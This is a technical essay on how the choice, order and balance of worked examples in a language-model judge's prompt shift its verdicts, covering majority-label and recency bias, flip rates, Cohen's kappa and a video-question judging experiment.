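# How the choice, order and labels of worked examples change a language-model judge's verdicts

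## What is a judge with worked examples, and when is its sensitivity to them a fault?

A language-model judge is a language model that reads a case, or an answer written by another model, and returns a verdict on it. The verdict may be a single word such as "approve" or "reject", a score, or a choice between two answers. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), language models marked other models' answers to trivia questions with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use judges because human reviewers are slow and expensive and simple text matching works badly on free-form answers.

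A language model that judges moral questions has no answer key, as it would for trivia, so it gets written principles for what to approve and what to reject. Its prompt often also includes a few worked examples, which are cases with their verdicts. Experiments can test how much the choice, order and labels of these examples affect the judge's later verdicts. The effect matters most when those verdicts are used to train another model.

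### From verdict to training signal

Training a model on a judge's verdicts is called AI feedback. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*, using it at the AI company Anthropic to replace human labels of harmfulness. One model wrote two answers to a request designed to provoke harmful behaviour. The judge then received the conversation, a principle (for instance, an instruction to choose the less harmful response) and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). The researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave each letter, rescaled so that the two added up to one. They combined 182,831 such comparisons with human judgements of helpfulness to train a preference model, which scores answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. Because no person labels the harmlessness comparisons in this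 method, any bias in the judge goes directly into the training data.

Bai and colleagues count worked examples as part of the constitution, though accounts of this method mostly discuss the principles. They put the examples before the comparisons that the judge had to decide. For the version in which the judge reasons before answering, they printed six examples, with preferred answers in the order B, B, A, B, A, B. The two-to-one majority for B looks like an accident. It may be fairly harmless when the judge compares two answers, since B is only the answer printed second. If the printing order is random, a lean towards B adds noise without favouring any kind of answer. Random order doesn't protect a judge that approves or rejects single answers, because a lean towards one verdict makes that judge more lenient or more severe.

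One reason to give a judge examples is that principles leave a lot open. *Case Law Grounding* (2023), which deals with content moderation among other decisions, points out that people read written guidelines subjectively, and that the guidelines can be incomplete or conflict with each other. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes a repository of precedents, concrete cases with their decisions, to guide how abstract principles are applied to new situations. Examples can also bring a judge closer to what its reviewers want. *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, a guide from the language-model tools company LangChain, describes a system that does this by inserting reviewers' corrections of the judge into its prompt. The system uses five examples by default and picks them at random if more are stored.

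### A small judge prompt

The following prompt is invented, and short enough to keep in mind.

> **Principle.** Reject an answer that helps the user deceive someone whom the deception would harm. Approve any other answer.
>
> **Case 1.** A user wants a cover story to keep a surprise party secret from the guest of honour. The assistant writes one. Verdict: approve.
>
> **Case 2.** A user wants a job reference that credits him with nursing experience he does not have. The assistant writes it. Verdict: reject.
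>
> **Case 3.** A user wants a polite excuse for missing a colleague's dinner. The assistant writes one. Verdict: approve.
>
> **Case 4.** A user is selling a car with failing brakes and wants an advert that calls it roadworthy. The assistant writes it. Verdict: reject.
>
> **New case.** A user knows that a friend is having an affair. The friend's wife has asked the user whether anything is wrong. The user wants a reply that avoids the matter, and the assistant drafts a kind message that tells her nothing. Verdict:

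The verdicts in the four worked cases follow fairly easily from the principle, but the verdict in the new case doesn't. Evasion may or may not count as deception, and the wife might be worse off knowing or worse off not knowing. Two of the examples are approvals and two are rejections, and the last one before the new case is a rejection. An experimenter can change either fact without changing the principle or the new case. Replacing Case 4 with another harmless fib makes the balance three approvals to one rejection, and reversing the list puts an approval last.

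Four cases can alter a verdict because of in-context learning, a language model's capacity to pick up a task from its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit (typically 10 to 100). The researchers did not update the model's weights in any of these conditions, so the demonstrations were only text for the model to continue. A recent textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), describes such examples as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs, but a list of decided cases contains more than one pattern. Whoever wrote the prompt above meant its cases to illustrate harmful deception, but a model can also pick up how often "approve" occurs and which verdict came last. Researchers call the tendency to favor the most frequent verdict majority-label bias, and the tendency to favor the latest verdicts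 recency bias.

### Verdict probabilities and log-odds

Before a language model prints a word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Take the probabilities of "approve" and "reject", rescale them to add up to one, and call the share for "approve" $p$. If the judge returns the likelier word, it approves whenever $p$ is above one half. The log-odds of approval are

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

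The log-odds of approval are zero when the judge is equally likely to approve or reject, positive when approval is more likely and negative when rejection is. An approval probability of 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1, 88% to 2 and 95% to 3. The sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, turns log-odds $\ell$ back into a probability $p$.

The reason for the detour is that evidence adds up on this scale. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write a model's belief in some concept $c$, against its complement $c'$, after examples $x$ as

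$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the model's lean before it saw any examples. The second measures how much more likely the examples are if $c$ holds than if it does not. The original tests mostly used yes-or-no questions about personality and outlook, so applying the equation to moral verdicts is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

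Suppose that swapping Case 4 for an approval adds 1 to the log-odds of approval in every case. A case at −0.4, or 40% for approval, rises to 0.6, or 65%, and its verdict flips. A case at −3 rises to −2, from about 5% to 12%, and remains a rejection. In a uniform shift like this, every verdict becomes more lenient, or more severe, by the same amount in log-odds, so the cases keep their ranking and subtracting one number restores the original verdicts. A case-specific shift moves some cases and leaves others alone, or moves them in opposite directions, so subtracting one number can't correct it. For example, if the replacement example concerned a marriage, it might shift the affair case a long way and have no effect on a case about used cars.

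A uniform shift towards leniency can turn rejections into approvals, but not approvals into rejections. So if changing the prompt produces flips in both directions, and more of them than random variation explains, the shift was at least partly case-specific. Flips in only one direction are less conclusive, because a case-specific shift could also produce them.

Shifts too small to flip a verdict can still matter. Bai and colleagues trained on the judge's probabilities after finding that these worked much better than verdicts alone. With probabilities as targets, a shift from 5% to 12% changes the training data even though the judge rejects the answer both times.

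### Content, order and balance

The content of the examples should affect the judge's verdicts. If the prompt includes a case that rejects a tactful silence, the verdict on the friend's affair should move towards rejection. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) apply the same principle to a test for written policies. They require a judge's verdicts to stay the same when a policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and to move in the right direction when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient. A judge that ignored the policy would fully meet the first requirement but fail the second, as would a judge that ignored its examples in an equivalent test.

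Order is different, because the four cases in the prompt set the same precedents in any sequence. In the additive equation, if each example bears on the question independently of the others, the total evidence is a sum, which is the same in any order. Statisticians call data of this kind exchangeable. Sequence can carry meaning in law, where a later ruling may overrule an earlier one, but then the prompt has to give dates or state that later cases prevail. If it does neither, it is a fault for the verdict to change when the list is reversed.

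Two papers give reason to expect this fault in language models generally. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests a condition that any ideal learner must meet on exchangeable data. Roughly, the learner's present prediction should equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing further data drawn from its own forecasts. The models met this condition on short sequences but drifted away from it on longer ones. According to *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), pretrained models do not in general satisfy the identities of exact Bayesian prediction, though their predictions can still stay close to an ideal learner's in total. So a model can perform well on average and still be affected by the order of its examples. Both papers are about statistical prediction, and neither estimates the size of the effect on a moral judge.

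Label balance is the ambiguous case, because whether a judge should follow it depends on how the prompt's author chose the examples, which the prompt alone doesn't show. A prompt might contain three approvals and one rejection. If the author drew them at random from an archive of past decisions, the balance is evidence that most cases of this sort deserve approval, and the judge has some reason to lean towards approval when in doubt. If the author wanted a lenient judge and picked examples to match, the lean carries out an instruction. If the author used whatever examples were available, the lean is an artefact.

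Current practice suggests that example sets often favor one verdict by accident. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, observe that developers usually choose examples to illustrate good answers or take them from a strong system's output, and both methods produce mostly approvals. The procedure that LangChain describes could produce the opposite imbalance. It stores the cases in which a reviewer overruled the judge, so if the judge is too lenient, the stored examples will be mostly rejections. That imbalance at least counters a known error, and the reviewers might welcome it. An imbalance from random selection has no such justification, and it is common. Even from a large pool split evenly between the two verdicts, five random examples split four to one or worse in three draws out of eight. An author who wants a strict judge can write strictness into the principle,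 where other people can see and dispute it.

### Counting changed verdicts

Suppose a judge rules on ten new cases with the original prompt, then with the same prompt again, and then with the same examples in reverse order. A stands for approve and R for reject.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | A | A | A | A | A | R | R | R | R |
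| Original, run again | A | A | A | A | A | R | R | R | R | R |
| Examples reversed | A | A | A | A | R | R | A | A | R | R |

The acceptance rate is the share of cases the judge approves, and the flip rate is the share whose verdict changes when the prompt changes but the case does not. Reversing the examples leaves the acceptance rate at 60%, but the flip rate is 40% because cases 5 and 6 lose their approval while cases 7 and 8 gain it. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show that order affected the verdicts.

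Some of that is noise. Jitter, the flip rate when the identical prompt is run again, is 10% here (from case 6), and subtracting it leaves 30 percentage points for the reversal. Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words, and still measured jitter between 0.7% and 6.8%, depending on the model. Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini, the model with the most jitter, would have looked like the least stable of their four main judges.

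Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two unrelated judges with the same acceptance rates. The original and the reversed prompt agree on 60% of cases. Two unrelated judges that each approve 60% would agree on $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$. Kappa is therefore $0.08/0.48$, or about 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

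In real data too, a judge can accept about as many answers as humans do but disagree with them about which ones. Ahmad and colleagues gave a judge four worked examples, one approval and three rejections, and had it decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. The judge accepted 58.0% of 200 answers and the human consensus accepted 56.5%, but the judge accepted 33 answers that the consensus rejected and rejected 30 that it accepted. They agreed on the other 137, a kappa of about 0.36, while the two human annotators reached 0.69 with each other.

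Raw agreement can also overstate how well a judge performs. In the trivia study, Thakur and colleagues found that judges agreeing with humans on more than 90% of answers could still assign scores more than 10 points away from the human ones. They replaced Cohen's kappa with Scott's pi, which computes chance agreement from the two raters' pooled acceptance rate. The two measures are equal when the raters' acceptance rates are equal, as in the table. When the rates differ, kappa is higher, so a judge that a prompt has made more lenient than the humans scores better on kappa than on pi.

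### Stability without an answer key

Thakur and colleagues could measure accuracy on trivia because individual human markers matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. We can't expect that much agreement about the friend's affair, so "accuracy" there would mean agreement with whichever people supplied the labels.

Detecting a flip doesn't require deciding which verdict is morally right. If reversing the examples changes the verdict on the affair, neither the case nor the principle can explain the change. Flips also give a lower bound on the error rate, again without an answer key. If each case has one right verdict, every flipped case has exactly one wrong verdict across the two prompts, so the average error rate is at least half the flip rate. In the table, four cases flip, so at least four of the twenty verdicts (20%) are wrong.

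Some cases may have no single right verdict, and a flip on one of those is arbitrary but not mistaken. Weng and colleagues separate the clear cases from those on which human labels differ, and treat a flip on a clear case as a measurement failure when the policy has been reworded without changing its meaning. That excuses some instability in an evaluation, but it is less reassuring in training, because even an arbitrary verdict on the affair affects what the assistant learns to write to the wife.

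A judge can also easily be stable without judging well. Its flip rate is zero if it rejects everything, or if it approves the forged nursing reference every time.

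## Why do the labels and positions of examples pull the answer?

The evidence for majority-label bias and recency bias starts with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) investigated why its accuracy varied so widely when they changed only the examples in its prompt. They and most of the researchers who followed them studied ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. These tasks have answer keys and mostly no moral content. Hate-speech detection is the closest to a moral verdict.

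### Three biases in GPT-3

The clearest experiment used a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the smallest of the three in the study. The researchers gave it four labelled film reviews and had it label new ones from a set that was half positive and half negative, so an unbiased model would answer "Positive" about half the time. When one label outnumbered the other among the four examples, the answers leaned heavily towards that label. Position mattered too. When two positive reviews were followed by two negative ones, the answers leaned strongly towards "Negative", although the labels were balanced. But when three positive reviews were followed by one negative review, nearly 90% of the answers were "Negative", so the example nearest the new review outweighed the other three combined.

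A prompt with only one example is as unbalanced as possible because it shows only one label. On DBPedia, a task of sorting texts into 14 topics, adding a single example lowered the small model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues traced drops of this kind to the model repeating the label of its one example. But on the same task, one example raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, from 22.0% to 79.3%. The large model was not more stable on every task, though. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy with four examples varied more between example sets than the small model's did (a standard deviation of 19.4 points against 11.9).

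The same tendency appeared when the answer could be any word. After seeing four solved examples, the small model completed facts, such as a person's place of birth. It repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, when it should have done so only 24.7% of the time. The excess was 8.5 percentage points for the first example, 8.3 for the second, 14.3 for the third and 16.1 for the fourth.

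The paper's remaining bias, common-token bias, comes from the model's training text rather than from the examples. GPT-3 tended to choose answer words that are common in that text. On DBPedia, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally frequent. A judge could have the same bias toward common verdict words. "Reject" and "unacceptable" are not equally common in English, so replacing one with the other might change the acceptance rate.

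According to Zhao and colleagues, the three biases typically combine into a simple shift in the model's output. In their example, a prompt made the model label too many reviews positive. Raising the cut-off for "Positive" from a probability of 0.50 to 0.68, a move of about 0.75 in log-odds, brought accuracy to 94%. The model could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. This is close to what a uniform shift would produce, and the paper's proposed correction method depends on such a shift.

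### A model of the pull

A small formula shows how the two example biases combine. Let $c$ be the pull of the new case and the principle together, in log-odds of approval. Let $v_i$ be $+1$ if worked example $i$ is an approval and $-1$ if it is a rejection, and let $w_i$ be the weight of its position. Then

$$\ell = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i .$$

Suppose four examples have weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 from first to last, and the case being judged leans slightly towards approval, with $c = 0.2$. Without examples, the judge would give the case a 55.0% chance of approval. The weights are invented to make the arithmetic easy, not measured from any judge.

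| Order of verdicts | Pull of the examples | Log-odds | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, approve, approve, reject | −0.3 | −0.1 | 47.5% |
| Reject, approve, approve, approve | +1.3 | 1.5 | 81.8% |
| Approve, approve, reject, reject | −0.9 | −0.7 | 33.2% |
| Reject, reject, approve, approve | +0.9 | 1.1 | 75.0% |

The top two rows contain the same four verdicts, three approvals and one rejection. Moving the rejection from last to first changes the result for the case from a narrow rejection to a comfortable approval.

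In this formula, majority-label bias only requires positive weights, while recency bias requires weights that grow towards the end. If all four weights were 0.375, which gives the same total, three approvals and a rejection would produce 72.1% in any order. The last example can outweigh the other three only if its weight exceeds their combined weight, as 0.9 exceeds 0.6. GPT-3's film-review answers suggest weights that rise about that steeply. Its fact completions suggest a gentler rise, since the excess for the fourth example is only about twice that for the first, though this comparison is rough because the excesses are percentages, not log-odds. Even a single model, therefore, probably doesn't have one set of weights for every task.

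The labels and order of the examples mostly don't change the verdict in clear cases. With $c = 3$, the chance of approval is 95.3% without examples, 93.7% with the rejection last and 98.7% with the rejection first. The verdicts that flip are on borderline cases, and a moral judge gets many of these.

In this formula, the examples shift every new case by the same amount, which is a large simplification. For the shift to vary between cases, an example's weight would have to depend on the new case as well as on the example's position.

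### Does it matter whether the labels are right?

The formula counts verdicts and ignores whether each one suits its case. One of the best-known results on in-context learning suggests that this simplification is roughly right. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) took prompts with 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random. Across six language models and 26 datasets, performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points and stayed well above performance without examples. Other changes had larger effects. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly help a model to recover a task it has already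 learned, by showing it the possible labels, the kind of text and the layout.

On that account, a developer could label the forged nursing reference as approved and the surprise party as rejected, and the judge's verdicts would change little. But the balance of approvals and rejections does matter. In their main experiment, Min and colleagues drew the random labels equally often, whatever the real proportions in the dataset. When they drew them in the real proportions instead, the loss shrank from 5.0 to 3.5 points for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and from 1.9 to 1.3 points for a model specially trained on in-context examples. Nearly a third of the loss that seemed to come from wrong labels therefore came from the wrong label balance.

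Later papers found that correct labels matter more than Min and colleagues had reported. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) fitted a line through accuracy and the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets. On average, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. The slope was near zero mainly on tasks where the model barely beat guessing and so had little accuracy to lose. It was steepest, at 0.815, on a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J lost as much as 80 points when every label was wrong. Min and colleagues had also noticed hate speech among their exceptions, so the average over many datasets may poorly predict how much wrong labels affect a model that makes moral judgments.

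An 80-point fall in accuracy can occur even when a model ignores the content of the posts. Suppose that nine in ten posts in a dataset are harmless. Correct examples will mostly be labelled "harmless", and reversing every label makes them mostly "hateful". A model that only repeated the most common label in its prompt would score 90% with the correct labels and 10% with the reversed ones. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* addresses this problem by repeating the test on unbalanced datasets with balanced examples. The average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX. Both the correctness and the balance of the labels matter, and an experiment that reverses labels in an unbalanced prompt measures the two effects together.

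In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) used 16 examples of each label so that reversing every label would keep the two balanced. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% expected by chance, which means that the model had largely adopted the reversed rule. Small models hardly changed their answers. Google's PaLM fell to 31% with every label reversed, but the versions given instruction tuning, which is further training to follow written requests, never fell below chance. Instruction tuning seems to have made these models rely more on the ordinary meaning of the label words.

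Measuring only accuracy can also miss part of the effect. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, looked at the probability that models gave to the right label. For LLaMa-2-70B, the largest model they tested, random labels lowered this probability on all nine tasks, and lowered it more as the prompt got longer. They also had models identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that no model could have seen in training. Nearly all the models did better than guessing, and these models must have learned the link between a message and its writer from the examples, because only the labels provided it.

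But with reversed labels, the models in this study remained less confident than with ordinary ones even when examples filled the prompt, and by then adding more examples made little difference. This is a problem for a developer whose principles depart from common opinion. If a principle forbids all white lies, examples of rejected white lies should move the judge towards rejection, but they may never make it as confident as it would be in a verdict it already favored.

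### Newer models

Majority-label bias still appears in models newer than GPT-3, though it looks weaker in larger ones. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found less of it in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones, using a film-review test with four examples. *BiasICL* (2025) found it in models that take images as well as text, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models diagnosed skin cancer and collapsed lungs more often when more of the example images carried a positive diagnosis. The increase was nearly linear, with exceptions when every example was positive. Ahmad and colleagues report the same bias in a judge, but mainly towards acceptance.

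Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, show that even correctly labelled examples can lower a model's accuracy. They edited film reviews to change the sentiment and changed the labels to match. For example, "I can say ... that this film is wonderful", labelled positive, became "I can't say ...", labelled negative. When all 32 examples in the prompt were edited ones, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.4% to 56.9% for the older Llama-2-7B. Replacing examples with neutral facts about the world lowered accuracy only mildly, so the edited reviews did harm beyond taking the place of ordinary ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that when many examples open with a negation, the model treats the negation as part of the rule. Similarly, if the verdict in every worked example depends on a hidden catch, a judge might find a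 catch in a case that has none.

The edited reviews had almost no effect on the largest models of two recent families, Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5. This is good evidence that scale and better training help on an easy task. It is weaker evidence about moral cases, where even a strong model may have a small $c$ and the examples may therefore affect its verdict more.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the most recent examples don't always have the most influence. The researchers edited 28 of the 32 examples and varied where the edited ones stood. Llama-2-7B did worst when they came last, with 58.1% accuracy against 70.1% when they came first. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B showed the opposite pattern, with 92.8% and 98.9% when the edited examples came last and 85.2% and 93.6% when they came first. Qiu and colleagues read the Llama-2 result as a sign that smaller models are especially sensitive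 to recent examples, but Qwen2.5-3B is the smallest model in the comparison. In the formula, some models seem to give the earliest examples the largest weights. A developer who places a precedent last to give it more influence could therefore be giving it less.

### Copying or inference?

There are two competing explanations for why labels pull the answer. The first is copying, where a word that has appeared often or recently becomes more likely to appear again, whatever it was attached to. This would be a clear defect in a judge. Language models do repeat themselves, and *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) describes earlier work on "copy bias", in which models reproduce wording from the examples instead of learning the task.

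On the inference account, the model treats the examples as evidence about its job, including the base rate (how often such cases deserve approval) and how strict the author wants it to be. Qiu and colleagues write this account as

$$p(y\mid x, D) \approx \int p(y\mid x,h)\,q(h\mid D)\,dh .$$

Here $D$ is the example set, $x$ the new case and $y$ the verdict. Each $h$ is a hypothesis about the task set by the prompt, such as "judge strictly", and $q(h\mid D)$ is its credence given the examples. The answer is an average over hypotheses, weighted by credence. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) takes a similar view and argues that models' quick adjustment to reversed or meaningless labels is consistent with Bayesian learning. Copying alone can't explain that adjustment, because a model has to detect which label goes with which kind of text. But many non-Bayesian learning rules would also produce it.

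The majority effect does not settle the matter, since both accounts predict it. Order does better. Consider a learner that starts with no idea of the approval rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After $a$ approvals and $r$ rejections it expects the next case to be an approval with probability

$$\frac{a+1}{a+r+2}.$$

Three approvals and one rejection give a 4/6 chance of approval, or log-odds of 0.69. Adding the case's own pull of 0.2 (calculated as if both verdicts were equally common) gives 0.89, a 70.9% chance of approval. This calculation doesn't use the order of the four verdicts, so a judge that returns 47.5% in one order and 81.8% in another is either doing something different or doing something in addition. GPT-3 departed further from this calculation when it saw three positive reviews and then a negative one. It almost always answered "Negative", even though the balance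 of evidence favored "Positive".

Kossen and colleagues ran an experiment that counts against the pure form of both accounts. They showed models correctly labelled examples followed by equally many with reversed labels, the same two runs in the opposite order, or the two kinds in alternation. By the end of each condition, the models had seen equal numbers of both kinds. An ideal learner that treats all its evidence alike would make the same predictions in all three conditions, but the models' predictions differed, leaning towards whichever rule had come last. Simple copying doesn't explain this either. Reversing the labels of a balanced set leaves both label words about as frequent as before, so a model that only echoed recent words would not favour the recent rule.

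The best explanation is that the model infers a rule from its examples but gives more weight to the nearer ones. This weighting may be reasonable for predicting ordinary text, where topics change and the last paragraph is usually a better guide to the next than the first page is. It becomes a fault when the text is a list of examples that should count equally. Kossen and colleagues did not test models trained on human feedback, as most current assistants are, and the reversed position effects in newer models suggest that the weighting has since changed.

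Two further experiments could help distinguish between these explanations in a moral judge. One is to state in the prompt how the examples were chosen, for instance that the author picked three approvals and one rejection for variety and that the mix carries no information about other cases. This note should largely remove the effect of the balance if the judge was inferring a base rate, but not if it was copying. If the effect remained, however, the result would be hard to interpret, because the judge might not have acted on the note. When Kossen and colleagues told their models that the labels were reversed, the instruction helped at first but stopped helping as examples accumulated.

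The other experiment keeps every verdict in its place and changes how hard one of the cases is. Rejecting a polite excuse for missing dinner reveals a lot about an author's strictness, while rejecting a forged nursing reference reveals almost nothing, since nearly anyone would reject it. If the excuse replaces the reference, a judge that infers strictness should become more severe on the friend's affair, but one that copies labels should return the same verdict, because the labels and their order haven't changed. The experimenter would also need new cases that resemble neither example, to rule out that the judge is merely responding to the excuse's likeness to the affair.

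## Does a judge approve more when most of its examples are approvals?

A judge may not share the majority-label bias found in classifiers, because its prompt also contains a rule for deciding. Ahmad and colleagues tested this directly by changing the mix of verdicts among a judge's four worked examples and comparing its verdicts on the same answers. With three approvals and one rejection, the judge's approval rate was 20 to 30 percentage points above the human rate. With one approval and three rejections, the two rates were about equal. They conclude that unbalanced examples can make a judge too lenient but not too strict. Their evidence is good for the first claim but thin for the second.

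### The video-question experiment

The judge assessed answers to questions about short video clips, not moral cases. A video model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, answered the questions, and a text-only judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The judge's prompt defined a direct match, an indirect match and a mismatch. Both kinds of match counted as approval ("Yes") and a mismatch as rejection ("No"). The verdict was whichever word had the higher probability. The questions came from two public datasets. Reference answers are often phrases in NExT-QA and mostly single words in MSVD-QA.

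The researchers drew the worked examples from NExT-QA's training data and used the same sets for both NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Set S2 had one approval and three rejections, S3 had three approvals and one rejection, and S4 and S5 had two of each. Two people who could not see the judge's verdicts labelled 200 answers from each dataset as acceptable or not. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, settled their 30 disagreements on NExT-QA and 28 on MSVD-QA. In the final labels, 113 answers on NExT-QA (56.5%) and 127 on MSVD-QA (63.5%) were acceptable.

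The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published error counts. Sensitivity is the share of human-approved answers that the judge approved, and specificity is the share of human-rejected answers that it rejected.

| Dataset | Set (approvals : rejections) | Acceptance rate | False approvals | False rejections | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | S2 (1:3) | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 73.5% | 62.1% |
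| NExT-QA | S4 (2:2) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| NExT-QA | S5 (2:2) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 68.1% | 62.1% |
| NExT-QA | S3 (3:1) | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 93.8% | 24.1% |
| MSVD-QA | S2 (1:3) | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 76.4% | 57.5% |
| MSVD-QA | S4 (2:2) | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 69.3% | 52.1% |
| MSVD-QA | S5 (2:2) | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 78.7% | 56.2% |
| MSVD-QA | S3 (3:1) | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 89.8% | 28.8% |

With S3, the judge approved 76% of the NExT-QA answers that humans had rejected, compared to 46% with S4 and 38% with S5. If a developer used the judge with S3 for training, most answers that people reject would earn a reward.

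### Which verdicts changed

The published totals don't track individual cases, but they do give the minimum number of verdicts that changed. On NExT-QA, approvals rose from 111 with S4 to 172 with S3, so at least 61 of the 200 verdicts changed, a flip rate of at least 30.5%. The judge rejected 89 answers with S4 and approved more than two-thirds of those with S3. By the human standard, at least 35 of the overturned rejections had been wrong and at least 26 had been right.

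Because S3 corrected more verdicts than it made wrong, the judge agreed with humans on 127 answers with S3 and only 118 with the balanced S4. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.195 for S3, about 0.17 for S4 and about 0.30 for S5, the other balanced set. Ahmad and colleagues treat S3's low kappa as a sign that the skew did harm, but S4's was lower. A judge that approved every answer would have agreed with humans on 113, so these results are not a reason to use S3. They suggest that this judge was poor at the task whichever examples it was given.

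S3 might have made the judge worse at telling good answers from bad, or it might only have lowered its cut-off for approval. The odds ratio helps to separate the two. It is the odds that the judge approves an answer humans approved, divided by the odds that it approves one they rejected. For S3 on NExT-QA,

$$\frac{106/7}{66/21} \approx 4.8 .$$

The ratio is about 2.0 for S4, 3.5 for S5 and 4.5 for S2. On MSVD-QA it is 3.5 for S3, within the range of 2.4 to 4.7 for the other sets. If the judge's log-odds follow a logistic distribution with the same spread for good and bad answers, shifting them all by the same amount leaves this ratio unchanged. The figures therefore fit a judge whose cut-off moved while its ability to tell good answers from bad stayed about the same. They are rough, because the S3 ratio on NExT-QA depends on only seven false rejections.

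Swapping one balanced set for the other barely changed the acceptance rate on NExT-QA, where the judge approved 111 answers with S4 and 110 with S5. But with S5 it made seven fewer false approvals and six fewer false rejections, so at least 13 verdicts changed, some in each direction. A uniform shift towards approval or rejection can't explain changes in both directions, and neither can label balance, which was the same in both sets. The cause might be the content or order of the examples, or it might be chance. Ahmad and colleagues ran each condition once, so they couldn't measure how much the verdicts vary between identical runs. Thirteen changes in 200 is 6.5%, and the least stable judge that Weng and colleagues tested changed 6.8% of its verdicts when they ran the same prompt again. Variation of that size could account for 13 changes but not 61.

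### Were the judged answers the same?

All these comparisons assume that the judge saw the same 200 answers each time. That needs checking, because both models in the pipeline could read the worked examples. The video model could use them as a guide to phrasing its answers, while the judge could use them as decided cases. An example could therefore raise the acceptance rate by changing the answers rather than the judging.

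Ahmad and colleagues report that the video model gave byte-for-byte identical answers to the sampled questions in every prompting condition. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute part of their results on the full test sets to changed answers. They say that examples with multi-word answers made the video model write longer answers, which helped on NExT-QA and hurt on MSVD-QA, where the reference answers are single words.

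These two statements are hard to reconcile. They could both be true if the researchers generated the sampled answers once and then had the judge reassess them with each example set. But the paper presents the identical text as the video model's output in each condition. If the video model was given different examples and still produced the same 400 answers, the examples had little effect on its output, and the explanation based on answer length is much weaker.

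The human labels also depend on the answers, so the single human rate for each dataset is the right comparison only if the answers didn't vary between sets. If they varied, the error counts would be unreliable. The jump in acceptance would remain, but the video model might have caused some of it. It is reasonable to accept the 200-case results as a test of the judge alone, because the paper describes the control explicitly and the error counts match the acceptance rates exactly. The results on the full test sets call for more caution.

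### Was label balance the cause?

S3 differed from the other sets in its questions as well as its verdicts. It had one question about causes, two about the timing of events and one that asked for a description, whereas the other sets had two about causes, one about timing and one that asked for a description. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this difference is too small to matter, partly because acceptance varied by only about 9 points between the three kinds of question. But that figure is for the questions being judged, so it doesn't limit how much the kind of question used in an example can affect the judge.

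Ahmad and colleagues also point to runs with a single worked example. On the full test sets, the judge's average approval rate was higher after one approval than after one rejection, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA. This is weak support because each average covers only two examples, and the approval rates after the two rejections differed by even more, 5.7 points on NExT-QA and 12.0 on MSVD-QA. They add that one of the two approvals belonged to S5, which had the usual mix of question types, but a single example can't have a mix of types.

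The single-example runs better show how much the result depends on which example is chosen. Across five examples, acceptance ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% on NExT-QA and from 65.0% to 78.7% on MSVD-QA. A researcher who tested only the example called S1 would have reported a gain of 16.1 points on NExT-QA over a prompt with no examples, but the average gain across all five was 5.9 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Changed answers may account for part of the variation, since these runs used the full test sets.

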